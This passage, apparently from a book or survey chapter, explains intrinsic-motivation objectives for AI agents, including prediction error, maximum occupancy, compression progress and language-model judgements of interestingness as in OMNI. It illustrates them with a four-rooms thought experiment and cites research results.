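An agent that maximises prediction error trains a model to predict what will happen next and receives a reward when the model is wrong. Pathak and colleagues built a well-known curious agent on this principle in 2017. One measure of the error is surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. An event with a predicted probability of 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits, and an event predicted with certainty has a surprise of 0. The agent receives no reward in a new place if its model predicts that place correctly, but it may still receive one in a place it has visited a thousand times if the model's predictions there are wrong.

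### The noisy television

The four rooms show how much these differences matter. Not counting waiting, an agent can meet 38 outcomes, with 4 in the switch room, 16 in the noise room, 16 in the sequence room and 2 in the help room. An agent that maximises the entropy of its outcomes tries to meet each equally often, so it spends 32/38, or 84%, of its days in front of the screens in the noise and sequence rooms. It enters the help room on two days in 38, and on one of those it chooses to leave the person without help, because that counts as a separate outcome.

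In the long run, an agent with a count bonus divides its time the same way, because it keeps going wherever its counts are lowest. But the bonus fades, and after the agent has seen each pattern in the noise room 100 times, it gets a bonus of only about 0.1 for seeing one again.

If novelty is measured by prediction error instead, both screens are worth 4 bits a day at first, because an untrained model gives each pattern a probability of 1/16. The sequence room's value falls to 0 once the agent has learnt the order, and the switches and the help button also become predictable. No model can predict the noise room's patterns better than chance, so that room stays at 4 bits and the agent ends up going there every day.

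Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that can't stop watching static. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that humans also prefer a noisy television under some conditions.

The count bonus avoids the trap only because the noise room has so few patterns. If the screen were a grid of 16 dots, each black or white at random, it could show 65,536 patterns. At one a day, the agent would need at least 179 years to see them all, and its bonus would hardly fade in that time. An agent that spread its time evenly over all outcomes would spend more than 99.9% of its days in the noise room.

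One remedy, used by Pathak and colleagues, is to have the agent predict only the features of a scene that help to identify which action it took. This excludes the noise, since no action affects it. It also excludes the sequence for the same reason, even though the agent could have learnt it.

Another remedy is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent where their predictions differ. In the noise room, all the models end up giving each pattern a probability of 1/16, so the reward disappears. In the sequence room, their predictions can differ until each model has learnt the order. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* describes such disagreement as a sign of structure that the models could still learn. Other designers reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself, so the agent's objective is to learn.

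### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that an agent should value variety in its future whatever it has already experienced. According to their maximum occupancy principle, an agent should act so that its future paths through actions and states are as varied as possible. From its current state s, it maximises

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)],

where E is the expected value and the sum runs over all future steps t. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how uncertain the result of that action is. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ discounts later steps.

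Unlike an empowered agent, which values having options, this one has to use them. It also doesn't need anything to be new. Pressing a button for the thousandth time still counts, as long as the agent might have done something else. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual view that curiosity evolved to help animals gain rewards. Under this principle, food is valuable because it lets the agent keep exploring.

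The agent avoids death for a similar reason, even when dying carries no penalty. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its future contains no variety. This is much like an empowered agent avoiding lava.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds, mostly with β = 0. They compared their agents with conventional agents rewarded for food or for staying alive, and made the conventional agents act at random just often enough for both kinds to live equally long. In a grid of four connected rooms, each with food in a corner, the occupancy agent built up its energy and visited all the rooms. When its energy ran low, it headed for food with little or no variation. The agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and an agent that moved entirely at random starved before it got far.

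A simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often led the cat round an obstacle and then ran for the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive also did this, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. A four-legged robot, whose run ended if it fell, learnt to walk and sometimes jumped or spun, without a reward for any of these movements.

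The agents can also value variety in another creature's movements. In one world, an agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1, because the pet's wandering added to the uncertainty about what would happen next. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. That description seems generous, since the agent would have the same reason to release any object that moved at random, such as a blowing leaf.

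*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything. The agent lived on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. The paper compares it with an active-inference agent, which tries to reach states it prefers while reducing its uncertainty. When the two agents' choices were about equally random and their lifespans were similar, the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. An empowered agent that looked five steps ahead stayed around one source.

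These results show that a preference for variety can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Much of this apparent purpose comes from the hunger, predators and falls that the designers built into the worlds. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the same preference produces a random walk in open space with none of these.

The four rooms contain no such dangers. Suppose that every room has four buttons, including the two rooms where pressing them does nothing. With α = 1, β = 0 and no discounting within a day, an occupancy agent gives equal probability to 17 possible days: waiting in the hub, or pressing one of four buttons in one of four rooms. It therefore enters each room on 4/17 of days, or about 24%. The agent does leave the hub, but it values pressing a button that does nothing as much as pressing one that helps somebody.

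If β = 1 as well, each button in the noise room can produce 16 patterns. Once the agent knows the order of the sequence, the noise room accounts for 64 of 77 possible days, so the agent spends 83% of its time there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar attraction when they made movement in one room of their grid random. Their agent spent more time in that room as β rose, but less as it gave more weight to the distant future, because it couldn't reliably get food there. Giving more weight to the future doesn't reduce the time spent in the noise room, because watching noise there has no later disadvantage.

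### When nothing new is left

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* objects that maximising coverage does not naturally lead to open-ended learning. The agent eventually visits everything it can reach equally often, and by then it has stopped learning. An efficient explorer of the four rooms would take about 76 days on average to meet all 38 outcomes. It would spend 54 of those days in the noise room, which often repeats patterns the agent has already seen. An agent that maximised state entropy would then keep revisiting the rooms for ever.

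Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to avoid this by producing more complex behaviour. Once a search has found all the simple behaviours, anything new has to be more complicated, and their neural networks can grow to produce it. They suggest defining open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. Even their small maze could satisfy this definition, since a robot can always stop at a slightly different point.

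They admit that a person would not be impressed by such a robot, and say that the difference between complexity and interesting complexity needs further research. Their reply works better in a world where new behaviours open up further ones. The search still has to find those behaviours among all the trivial variations, and the maze with missing walls shows how easily trivial variations can dominate the search.

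The maximum occupancy principle avoids inactivity because it rewards variety even in a world the agent knows completely. After the first 76 days in the four rooms, an occupancy agent would still choose doors and buttons at random. But it would have nothing left to learn, so it would not be open-ended in the sense of producing new and learnable behaviour.

### Choosing what counts as different

A large world has more outcomes than an agent can visit, so someone has to decide which outcomes count as the same. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* argues that coverage then depends completely on this choice. Suppose the four rooms stayed the same, but the agent's sensors recorded only that a screen was on. Each screen would then have one outcome instead of 16, leaving 8 outcomes in all. An agent that spread its time evenly across the outcomes would spend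 25% of its days at the screens instead of 84%, and half its days in the switch room.

Hazan and colleagues had to make such a choice for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose state consists of 29 numbers. To measure coverage, they kept the two numbers for its location and reduced the other 27 to five random combinations. They then divided each of these seven numbers into 15 or 16 ranges, which still gives about 194 million possible cells. A designer who cared about posture could have kept the joint angles and reduced the location instead, and the objective would have rewarded different exploration.

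Lehman and Stanley's experiments suggest that the choice need not be very precise. When they recorded a robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once, novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. It also worked when they divided the maze into a grid and treated all stopping points in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, it needed about 117,000 attempts on average, roughly three times as many as without the grid, but it still solved the maze far more reliably than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

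The exception was a description that recorded only the robot's distance from the goal. It treated robots in widely separated corners as the same if they were equally far from the goal, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

All the descriptions that worked well recorded position. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's stopping point because the goal in a maze is to reach a certain place, and they advise designers to ignore differences unrelated to the objective. This is sensible advice for solving a maze, but it requires knowing the objective. A description based on how often the robot turned left would be just as general and probably much less useful. The designer still decides what matters, but through the description instead of the reward, much as the choice of sensors affects what counts as control for an empowered agent.

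A universal measure of difference might remove the need for this choice. Lehman and Stanley mention one that Gomez proposed in 2009, based on algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. On such a measure, two behaviours are far apart if knowing one does little to shorten the description of the other. Two screens of random static are also far apart, so an agent that maximised this distance would again have a reason to watch the noise.

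## Maximising learning

An agent that seeks prediction errors ends up in the noise room because it never learns to predict the patterns there. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such agents in 1990. A year later he proposed rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions instead, which removes the reason to watch noise.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, justifies this reward by the value of short descriptions. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but anyone who knows it can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits than listing every position would take. A short description of the past usually captures some regularity that will still hold in the future. Schmidhuber concludes that every intelligent system with future goals should try to compress its experience, because this will help it plan. Like the argument for empowerment,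 this one doesn't depend on what the goals are.

The reward also explains why an agent should avoid two opposite kinds of boredom. An agent sitting in the dark can soon predict everything it will see, while one watching static can never learn to predict what comes next. Neither can improve its description, so neither gets any reward. The experiences that give a reward change as the agent learns. Schmidhuber's example is someone choosing a song, who should avoid both the one they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange to them. They should pick a song that is unfamiliar enough to surprise them but familiar enough that they quickly pick up its pattern. The choice depends on the listener, so people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than people who haven't.

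Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. He also concedes that many systems exist to solve problems given to them from outside, and that an ideal reward-maximiser would discover the uses of curiosity for itself. He still builds curiosity in because real agents have limited computing power and seldom receive other rewards.

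### Three measures of learning

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses θ about how the world works and gives each a probability. After it observes s, its information gain is

Σ p(θ|s) log₂ [p(θ|s) / p(θ)].

If an agent thinks each of four buttons is equally likely to be the one that helps someone, it gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information by finding out which one does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which gives the same value on average.

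Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write it as

log₂ p_new(s) − log₂ p_old(s),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives to the observation s before and after learning from it. If the probability rises from 1/16 to 1/2, the learning progress is 3 bits.

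Compression progress is the reduction in the length of the agent's shortest known description of its experience:

C_old(h) − C_new(h),

where h is everything the agent has experienced so far. The length C includes the bits needed to store the model itself as well as the details that the model can't predict. Schmidhuber stresses that the old and new descriptions have to cover the same history, since otherwise a day of extra experience would look like a loss.

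Compression progress differs from learning progress because it includes the size of the model. Suppose an agent has enough memory to store what the noise room showed on each date. Its new model gives yesterday's pattern a probability of 1, so its learning progress is 4 bits. But storing the pattern also made the model 4 bits larger, so its compression progress is 0.

Information gain is also limited because the agent can only choose among the hypotheses it started with. A simple statistical model, for example, will never predict the next digit of π better than chance. But a short program can generate all the digits, so an agent that searches among programs could get much better at predicting them.

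### The two screens

The noise room and the sequence room, with their 16 patterns each, both start with a surprise of 4 bits a day. Elmoznino and colleagues prove a formula that separates them:

expected surprise = information gain + remaining entropy,

where the remaining entropy is the uncertainty that an agent would still have if it knew exactly how the world worked. In the noise room, all 4 bits are remaining entropy. In the sequence room, all 4 are information gain.

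Suppose the agent knows that the sequence room shows each pattern once before starting again, but doesn't know the order. There are 16 possible patterns on the first visit, 15 on the second and so on, and the agent's information gain on each visit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible patterns.

| Visit | Surprise in sequence room | Information gain in sequence room | Surprise in noise room | Information gain in noise room |
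|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| 9 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| 15 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 bits | 0 |
| 16 onwards | 0 | 0 | 4 bits | 0 |

The whole sequence carries log₂(16!), or about 44 bits, of information. Compression progress comes later because, after 16 visits, storing the order takes as much space as the record itself, which is 64 bits at 4 bits a pattern. After 32 visits, the plain record takes 128 bits, and an agent that detects the repetition can replace the record with the 64-bit order and a short instruction to repeat it.

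*AIXIjs* (2017) shows the difference between surprise and information gain in a gridworld with a source of noise beside the agent's starting point. Agents that seek entropy stop exploring and watch the noise, while an agent that seeks information gain explores as usual. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an information-seeking agent also learns to predict what would have happened if it had acted differently.

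The other two rooms contain much less to learn. There are 24 ways to match four switches to four effects, so finding the right one gives log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Learning which button helps the person gives 2 bits. The four rooms provide about 51 bits in total, and an efficient agent collects them all within 21 days. After that, no room gives any reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them to waiting in the hub, or to help the person, even though it now knows how.

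Maximising learning therefore can't make an agent open-ended unless its environment always contains more to learn. Another learner could provide this. In 1997 Schmidhuber described two programs that proposed experiments to each other and bet on the results. The program whose prediction was wrong lost reward to the other, so each had an incentive to look for regularities that its opponent didn't know. Some natural and mathematical systems, such as the weather and the Mandelbrot set, also seem to present new puzzles after each discovery. An agent might study one of these for a very long time, but its open-endedness would be partly due to the system it was studying.

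### Measuring progress in practice

The noise room gives no reward to an agent that already knows it is noise, but an agent that doesn't know has to find out. If it starts out thinking a random screen and a fixed order are equally likely, it can rule out a fixed order once a pattern repeats before all 16 have appeared. This takes about six visits on average, and the agent learns 1 bit.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) observed something similar in a neural network. They showed it an image of a 0 that was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 that was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Their reward compared the network's prediction error with an estimate of what the error would have been before its latest update. Both images gave a reward at first, but the rewards fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that rewarded images for being different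 kept favouring the random digits.

A method that resists noise can explore less than alternatives when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated car in a valley, and measured what share of the possible combinations of position and speed it explored. When one action produced random readings, the method covered 67% and the best alternative 61%. Without the noise, it covered 76.5% and the best alternative 91%.

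Measuring learning progress also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to keep retraining its model during each run. Elmoznino and colleagues investigated whether a large sequence model could avoid this, since such a model can adapt its predictions to the examples in its input without retraining. They prove that, in general, no reward based on a finite number of the model's predictions will always equal the information gain on average. One difficulty is that an observation can improve the next prediction without teaching the agent anything about how the world works. For example, a passenger who already knows the whole bus route can still predict the next stop better after seeing the name of the current one. This problem doesn't arise when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses which of several separate experiments to run. In that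 case, one of their rewards approaches the true information gain as the number of observations grows.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

An agent can compute all three measures only after it has learned. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Vincent Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an open-ended agent needs to estimate progress beforehand. If it has a million datasets to choose from, it can't train on every one to see which one it learns the most from. It could train a second model to forecast its progress, but the right forecast changes whenever the agent learns something, and each example for the second model may require a full training run. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress on something can indicate how much more there is to learn.

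Their analysis starts from Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a string x and then stops. There is no general method for finding this program, and the program may take an extremely long time to run. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kʳ(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. As r increases, Kʳ(x) can fall but can't rise. A graph of Kʳ(x) against r is the string's runtime profile, and each drop is a breakthrough made possible by more computation.

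After 1,600 visits to the sequence room, for instance, the plain record is 6,400 bits long. The quickest program contains the whole record and prints it. A program that stores the order once and repeats it takes 64 bits plus a short loop. If a hidden formula had produced the order, a slower program might calculate it and be shorter still. For 1,600 visits to the noise room, even the shortest program would almost certainly be close to 6,400 bits, however long it could run.

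To calculate the chance of another breakthrough, Herrmann and Schmidhuber divide the description of a string into a model, which captures its regularities, and the remaining random detail. Suppose the agent has considered all models of up to t bits. Its last breakthrough came with a model of m bits, and the best full description it has found is k bits long. The stagnation length is t − m.

The proof then counts strings. If there are no more breakthroughs, the string has k − m bits of random detail, and about 2^(k−m) strings fit what the agent has seen. If another breakthrough is still to come, the model must have at least t bits, and only about 2^(k−t) strings fit. When all these strings are equally likely, the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

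2^(k−t) / 2^(k−m) = 2^−(t−m).

Each extra bit of stagnation halves it. With m = 20 and t = 100, the probability is about 2^−80, which is negligible.

This result is elegant but hard to apply directly. The formula leaves out a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so it is of little use when the stagnation length is only a few bits. Stagnation is also measured in bits of model size rather than in hours or steps. Converting it into running time requires the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the running times in the theory are mostly impossible in practice.

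The result also depends on which strings the world tends to produce. The calculation above uses what Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the Length Prior, under which all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the Algorithmic Prior, a computer produces strings by running randomly typed programs, so strings with short programs are more common.

The probability of another breakthrough falls exponentially under both priors, but it is higher under the Algorithmic Prior, by a factor of about 200 if k = 300 and t = 100. If a breakthrough does occur, the final description averages 200 bits under the Algorithmic Prior and 298 under the Length Prior. Expected progress is therefore about 10,000 times as large under the Algorithmic Prior, although with 80 bits of stagnation it is still tiny. A third prior, the Speed Prior, also makes strings less likely if they take a long time to compute, and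 it leaves almost no chance of further progress.

All else being equal, an agent should therefore work on the task on which it most recently made a breakthrough. The size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matters in this theory, whereas practical systems often favour the task with the largest recent improvement.

### Tests on three simple computers

Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the theory on three simple systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. A 2-tag system repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end, depending on the first symbol removed. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, where each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions, and they used all but the one that reads input.

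In each system, the researchers ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs for the 2-tag systems, 34 million for Rule 110 and 2.3 billion for Brainfuck. Sometimes a shorter program produced the same output as a longer one but took more steps. From these cases the researchers built runtime profiles, and compared the number of steps since the last breakthrough with the amount of compression still to come.

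In all three systems, the longer the wait since the last breakthrough, the less progress remained on average. The Algorithmic Prior again gave a higher estimate of remaining progress than the Length Prior. The main departure from the theory was that the Speed Prior left more room for progress, especially in Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

These results suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on impossible running times, but the tests didn't include a learning agent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber obtained the profiles by running every program, which is the computation a forecast is supposed to avoid. A neural network finds some regularities easily and misses others, but they assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the best possible description. A more direct test would compare how much two agents learnt when one chose tasks by how recently it had made progress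 and the other chose them in some other way.

The priors may also fit the real world poorly. Biology has produced discoveries for centuries, and few people would expect them to stop after one quiet year. Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that in such fields the whole history of progress should matter, but leave open how to describe a prior with this property.

### The Artificial Agency Program

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes a broader claim for learning. He takes increasing the rate of compression as "a single core objective of human and artificial agents", and proposes a programme of research to test what follows. His agent would maximise

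J = E Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rₜ − costs),

where rₜ is the improvement in the agent's predictions of a recent stretch of experience and γ discounts later steps. The costs cover observing, acting, computing and remembering, each with its own weight.

With these costs, an agent that had learnt everything in the four rooms would no longer be indifferent. It would stay in the hub and avoid even looking around, because each visit would add to its costs without teaching it anything. In response, Csaky proposes letting the agent improve its own sensors, actions and computing power, and argues that it will accept the costs of improvements that let it learn more later. He also wants agents to operate in the physical world, because there is less to discover in a computer sandbox.

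One of Csaky's hypotheses is that learning and control usually increase together across a wide range of environments. He allows for exceptions, such as the agent that knows the sequence by heart but has no control over the screen. He would count it against the hypothesis if agents got better at predicting without gaining control on important tasks. The proposed tests begin with small gridworlds, move on to puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out, and end with large models that decide when to observe, act or think.

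The programme is a working draft by one author and reports no experiments. Its claim about people is particularly weak, because Csaky supports it with an analogy to the physicist John Wheeler's idea that physics depends on observers asking yes-or-no questions, which isn't evidence about human motives. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people tracked their own learning progress as they explored. That makes learning a plausible human motive, but people usually have other motives when they comfort a crying child or go to bed early.

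### Learnable but trivial

Many learnable things aren't worth learning. In a corridor with endless sequence rooms, each with its own arbitrary order, an agent could gain 44 bits per room for ever. It would count as open-ended, like the agent with the endless wallpaper designs, but it would only memorise lists. Even in the original four rooms, the agent gains 22 times as much from learning the sequence as from learning how to help the person.

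Defenders of compression progress can reply that it doesn't treat all patterns alike. Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish patterns that are compressible by themselves from those that also shorten the agent's description of what it already knows. An arbitrary order helps compress only its own screen, whereas the law of gravity helps compress observations of apples, tides and planets. Schmidhuber reserves "discovery" for unusually large improvements in compression, and expects an agent to get bored with anything that takes more effort to compress than the alternatives. An agent with varied experience and limited time might therefore leave the corridor to study physics.

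This discourages the agent from learning small, isolated facts, but the savings also depend on how much data something produces. If each pattern in the sequence room were an image of a million random black or white dots, the agent would save about 16 million bits when the cycle first repeated. Learning which button helps the person would still save only a few bits per press, so the screen's higher resolution would make the agent prefer it.

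Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect a maturing agent to recognise the kinds of material that are usually worth studying, such as mathematical proofs. This would improve its forecasts of compression progress, but two discoveries that save the same number of bits would still earn the same reward, whatever they were about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are reluctant to have a language model supply human judgement, because what is useful for a person to learn next may not be useful for a machine. This objection is fair if the aim is for the machine to learn as much as possible, but it doesn't help anyone who cares what the machine learns about.

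## Letting human judgement decide what is interesting

A learning agent could stay busy for ever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give this example in *OMNI* and argue that simple formulas for interestingness have consistently failed, although people can usually tell which tasks are worth learning. They compare this ability to recognising obscenity, about which a US judge said, "I know it when I see it".

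Zhang and colleagues therefore propose asking a language model what is interesting. People often write about what interests or bores them, and a model trained on huge amounts of this text should have learned much of their judgement. Lehman and Stanley, who devised novelty search, worked on the proposal.

### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI first looks for tasks on which the agent is improving. The agent regularly attempts every task on a list, and the program keeps two running averages of its success rate on each, one of which responds faster to recent attempts. The gap between the averages is the task's learning progress. If the agent always fails a task or always completes it, the gap is zero. The program ignores the direction of the gap, so the agent also practises tasks it is starting to forget.

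A language model then labels tasks as interesting or boring. Its prompt contains a description of the environment, a list of what the agent already does well, and a request for help in learning as many "interestingly different skills" as possible. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, and the agent practises tasks in proportion to their final weights.

Suppose the agent is making equal progress on "collect wood" and on nine variations, from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood". If practice is divided by learning progress alone, each task gets a tenth of it. If the model labels the variations boring, each has a weight of 0.001 against 1 for "collect wood", which then gets 1/(1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99%, of the practice.

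Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring repetitions and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. In BabyAI, the agent moved around a small grid and followed instructions of up to five steps. The third world was AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learnt over ten runs. A task counted as learnt when the agent's success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

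| Environment | Random choice of task | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364 tasks) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (no fixed list) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is good evidence that near-duplicate tasks waste an agent's time, since OMNI learnt more tasks even when the boring ones counted. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 understood what people find interesting, because Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were boring and GPT-3 mostly had to recognise repetition. It did this about as well as an "oracle" built for comparison. OMNI also kept its advantage when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of the interesting ones.

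The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of easier tasks from the effect of more interesting ones. The agent that used learning progress alone had to choose from randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too difficult, whereas the tasks GPT-4 proposed were both easier and more interesting.

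### Generating the world as well as the task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by having language models write the environments. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its robots have solved or failed. To create a new task, it picks an old one at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it and gives them to a language model, which describes a new task in words. A model then writes the code for a simulated world, a reward and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and has up to five attempts to fix it.

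Next, a language model compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher checking the literature after having an idea. If the task passes, the system trains a robot on it, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the language model can revise the task a limited number of times before the system records a failure.

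In one run, after robots had learnt to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learnt to cross it. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Robots completed 16 tasks in this run and failed 6. Each task had its own specialist policy, so no single agent accumulated all these skills. A longer run produced a much wider range of tasks over 200 rounds, but it skipped the training and assumed that robots could solve every task.

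When Faldor and colleagues removed the interest checks, the system produced less varied tasks. Removing the archive had a similar effect. The full system also did better on a measure of progress that counted tasks only if they were new, solved and interesting. However, a foundation model judged whether the tasks were interesting, which favours a system that has already used such a model to filter its tasks in the same way. The tests of success were also imperfect, and their results matched people's verdicts 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

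### The help room

The general objectives in the previous sections gave an agent no reason to prefer the help room to the others. A language model would probably choose it if told in its prompt that one of the buttons there helps a person, because people have written far more about why helping matters than about the enjoyment of memorising 16 arbitrary patterns. The reason to choose the room therefore comes from people. If the model were told only that one of four buttons turns on a green light, it would have no such reason.

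OMNI uses this judgement to decide what an agent should learn, not what it should do. As with other rewards for learning, the agent loses its reason to return once it has mastered the button, so the person would get help only while the agent was practising. To keep the agent helping, a designer would also have to apply human judgement to how it uses its skills.

### Do language models share people's interests?

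The OMNI experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Researchers now also use language models to judge research ideas and mathematical conjectures, and have begun to check these judgements against people's.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was right. Some potions had related recipes, so solving one could help with another. Nobody told the players which potion to aim for, and the human players received no extra reward for learning recipes.

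People explored the potions gradually, and their approaches varied. Most models either kept making one potion they had already solved or did surprisingly badly. Fifty runs of the same model varied little. Telling models to reason step by step, or to respond as the student participants would, made their behaviour only slightly more like people's.

This is good evidence against using these models as substitutes for curious people. It is weaker evidence against OMNI, in which the model judges tasks for another agent. If that agent kept making a potion it had mastered, it would show no learning progress, so OMNI would direct it to other tasks.

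Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested a judgement closer to the one OMNI needs. They asked 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate from 0 to 100 how interesting competition problems were. The models' average ratings accounted for about 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. The ratings of half the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the average about as well as possible.

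The models were much worse at reproducing the range of opinions. Turning the ratings of half the people into those of the other half would mean moving each rating by 9.5 points on average. Turning a model's ratings into people's would mean moving each by an average of 12.4 points for the closest model and between 15.6 and 21.9 for the others. Reasoning models also treated interest and difficulty as almost the same thing, whereas people's ratings of the two were only moderately related.

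A system that relies on one model's ratings may therefore pursue what people like on average and neglect tasks that a minority would find fascinating, although the study used only 18 problems. Combining ratings from several models helped, and the best combinations matched the range of human opinions about as well as another group of people did.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff studies what mathematicians select in the course of their work, rather than the ratings they give when a researcher asks. His main source is Mathlib, a library of mathematics with computer-checked proofs. It contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand, and its contributors single some out in three ways. They mark 3,205 as main results of their files, include some in lists such as a well-known one of 100 theorems, and refer to 1,684 by a name,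 such as Fermat's little theorem. These three groups overlap very little.

Gangloff tried to predict the choices from 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved a theorem. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to it, the number of hypotheses and how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on. Another feature, dependency height, is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. The predicted interest of a theorem x is a weighted sum:

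I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x),

where each φ is a feature, expressed as a percentile within the theorem's area of mathematics, and each w is a weight that the program learns from mathematicians' choices.

Gangloff measured the quality of a prediction by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a theorem mathematicians singled out scores higher than one they did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two selected theorems score 9 and 5, and three others score 7, 4 and 2, the selected theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. He compared theorems only within the same area.

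| Basis for ranking theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 early features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Early features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

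No single feature predicted interest as well as the full set, which counts against systems that measure interest with just one of them. Adding information about a theorem's later use didn't improve the predictions, so an agent could estimate a theorem's interest without waiting to see whether anyone uses it.

The language model in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. When it was also given the proofs, it did about as well as the features on main results and named results, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks. Such knowledge helps predict which results mathematicians will list, but it is less useful for judging a discovery in a field that has no canon yet.

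These results weaken the claim that no formula can capture what people find interesting, since a weighted sum of simple measurements did about as well as a language model. But the formula depends on human judgement, because its weights come from mathematicians' choices. Mathematics also suits such formulas unusually well, since every statement, proof and dependency can be measured.

### Shared and individual taste

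An agent that relies on human judgement needs to know whose judgement to use. Gangloff therefore divided the weights into a shared part and a deviation for each way of singling out theorems. He then checked how much predictive power remained with the shared weights alone:

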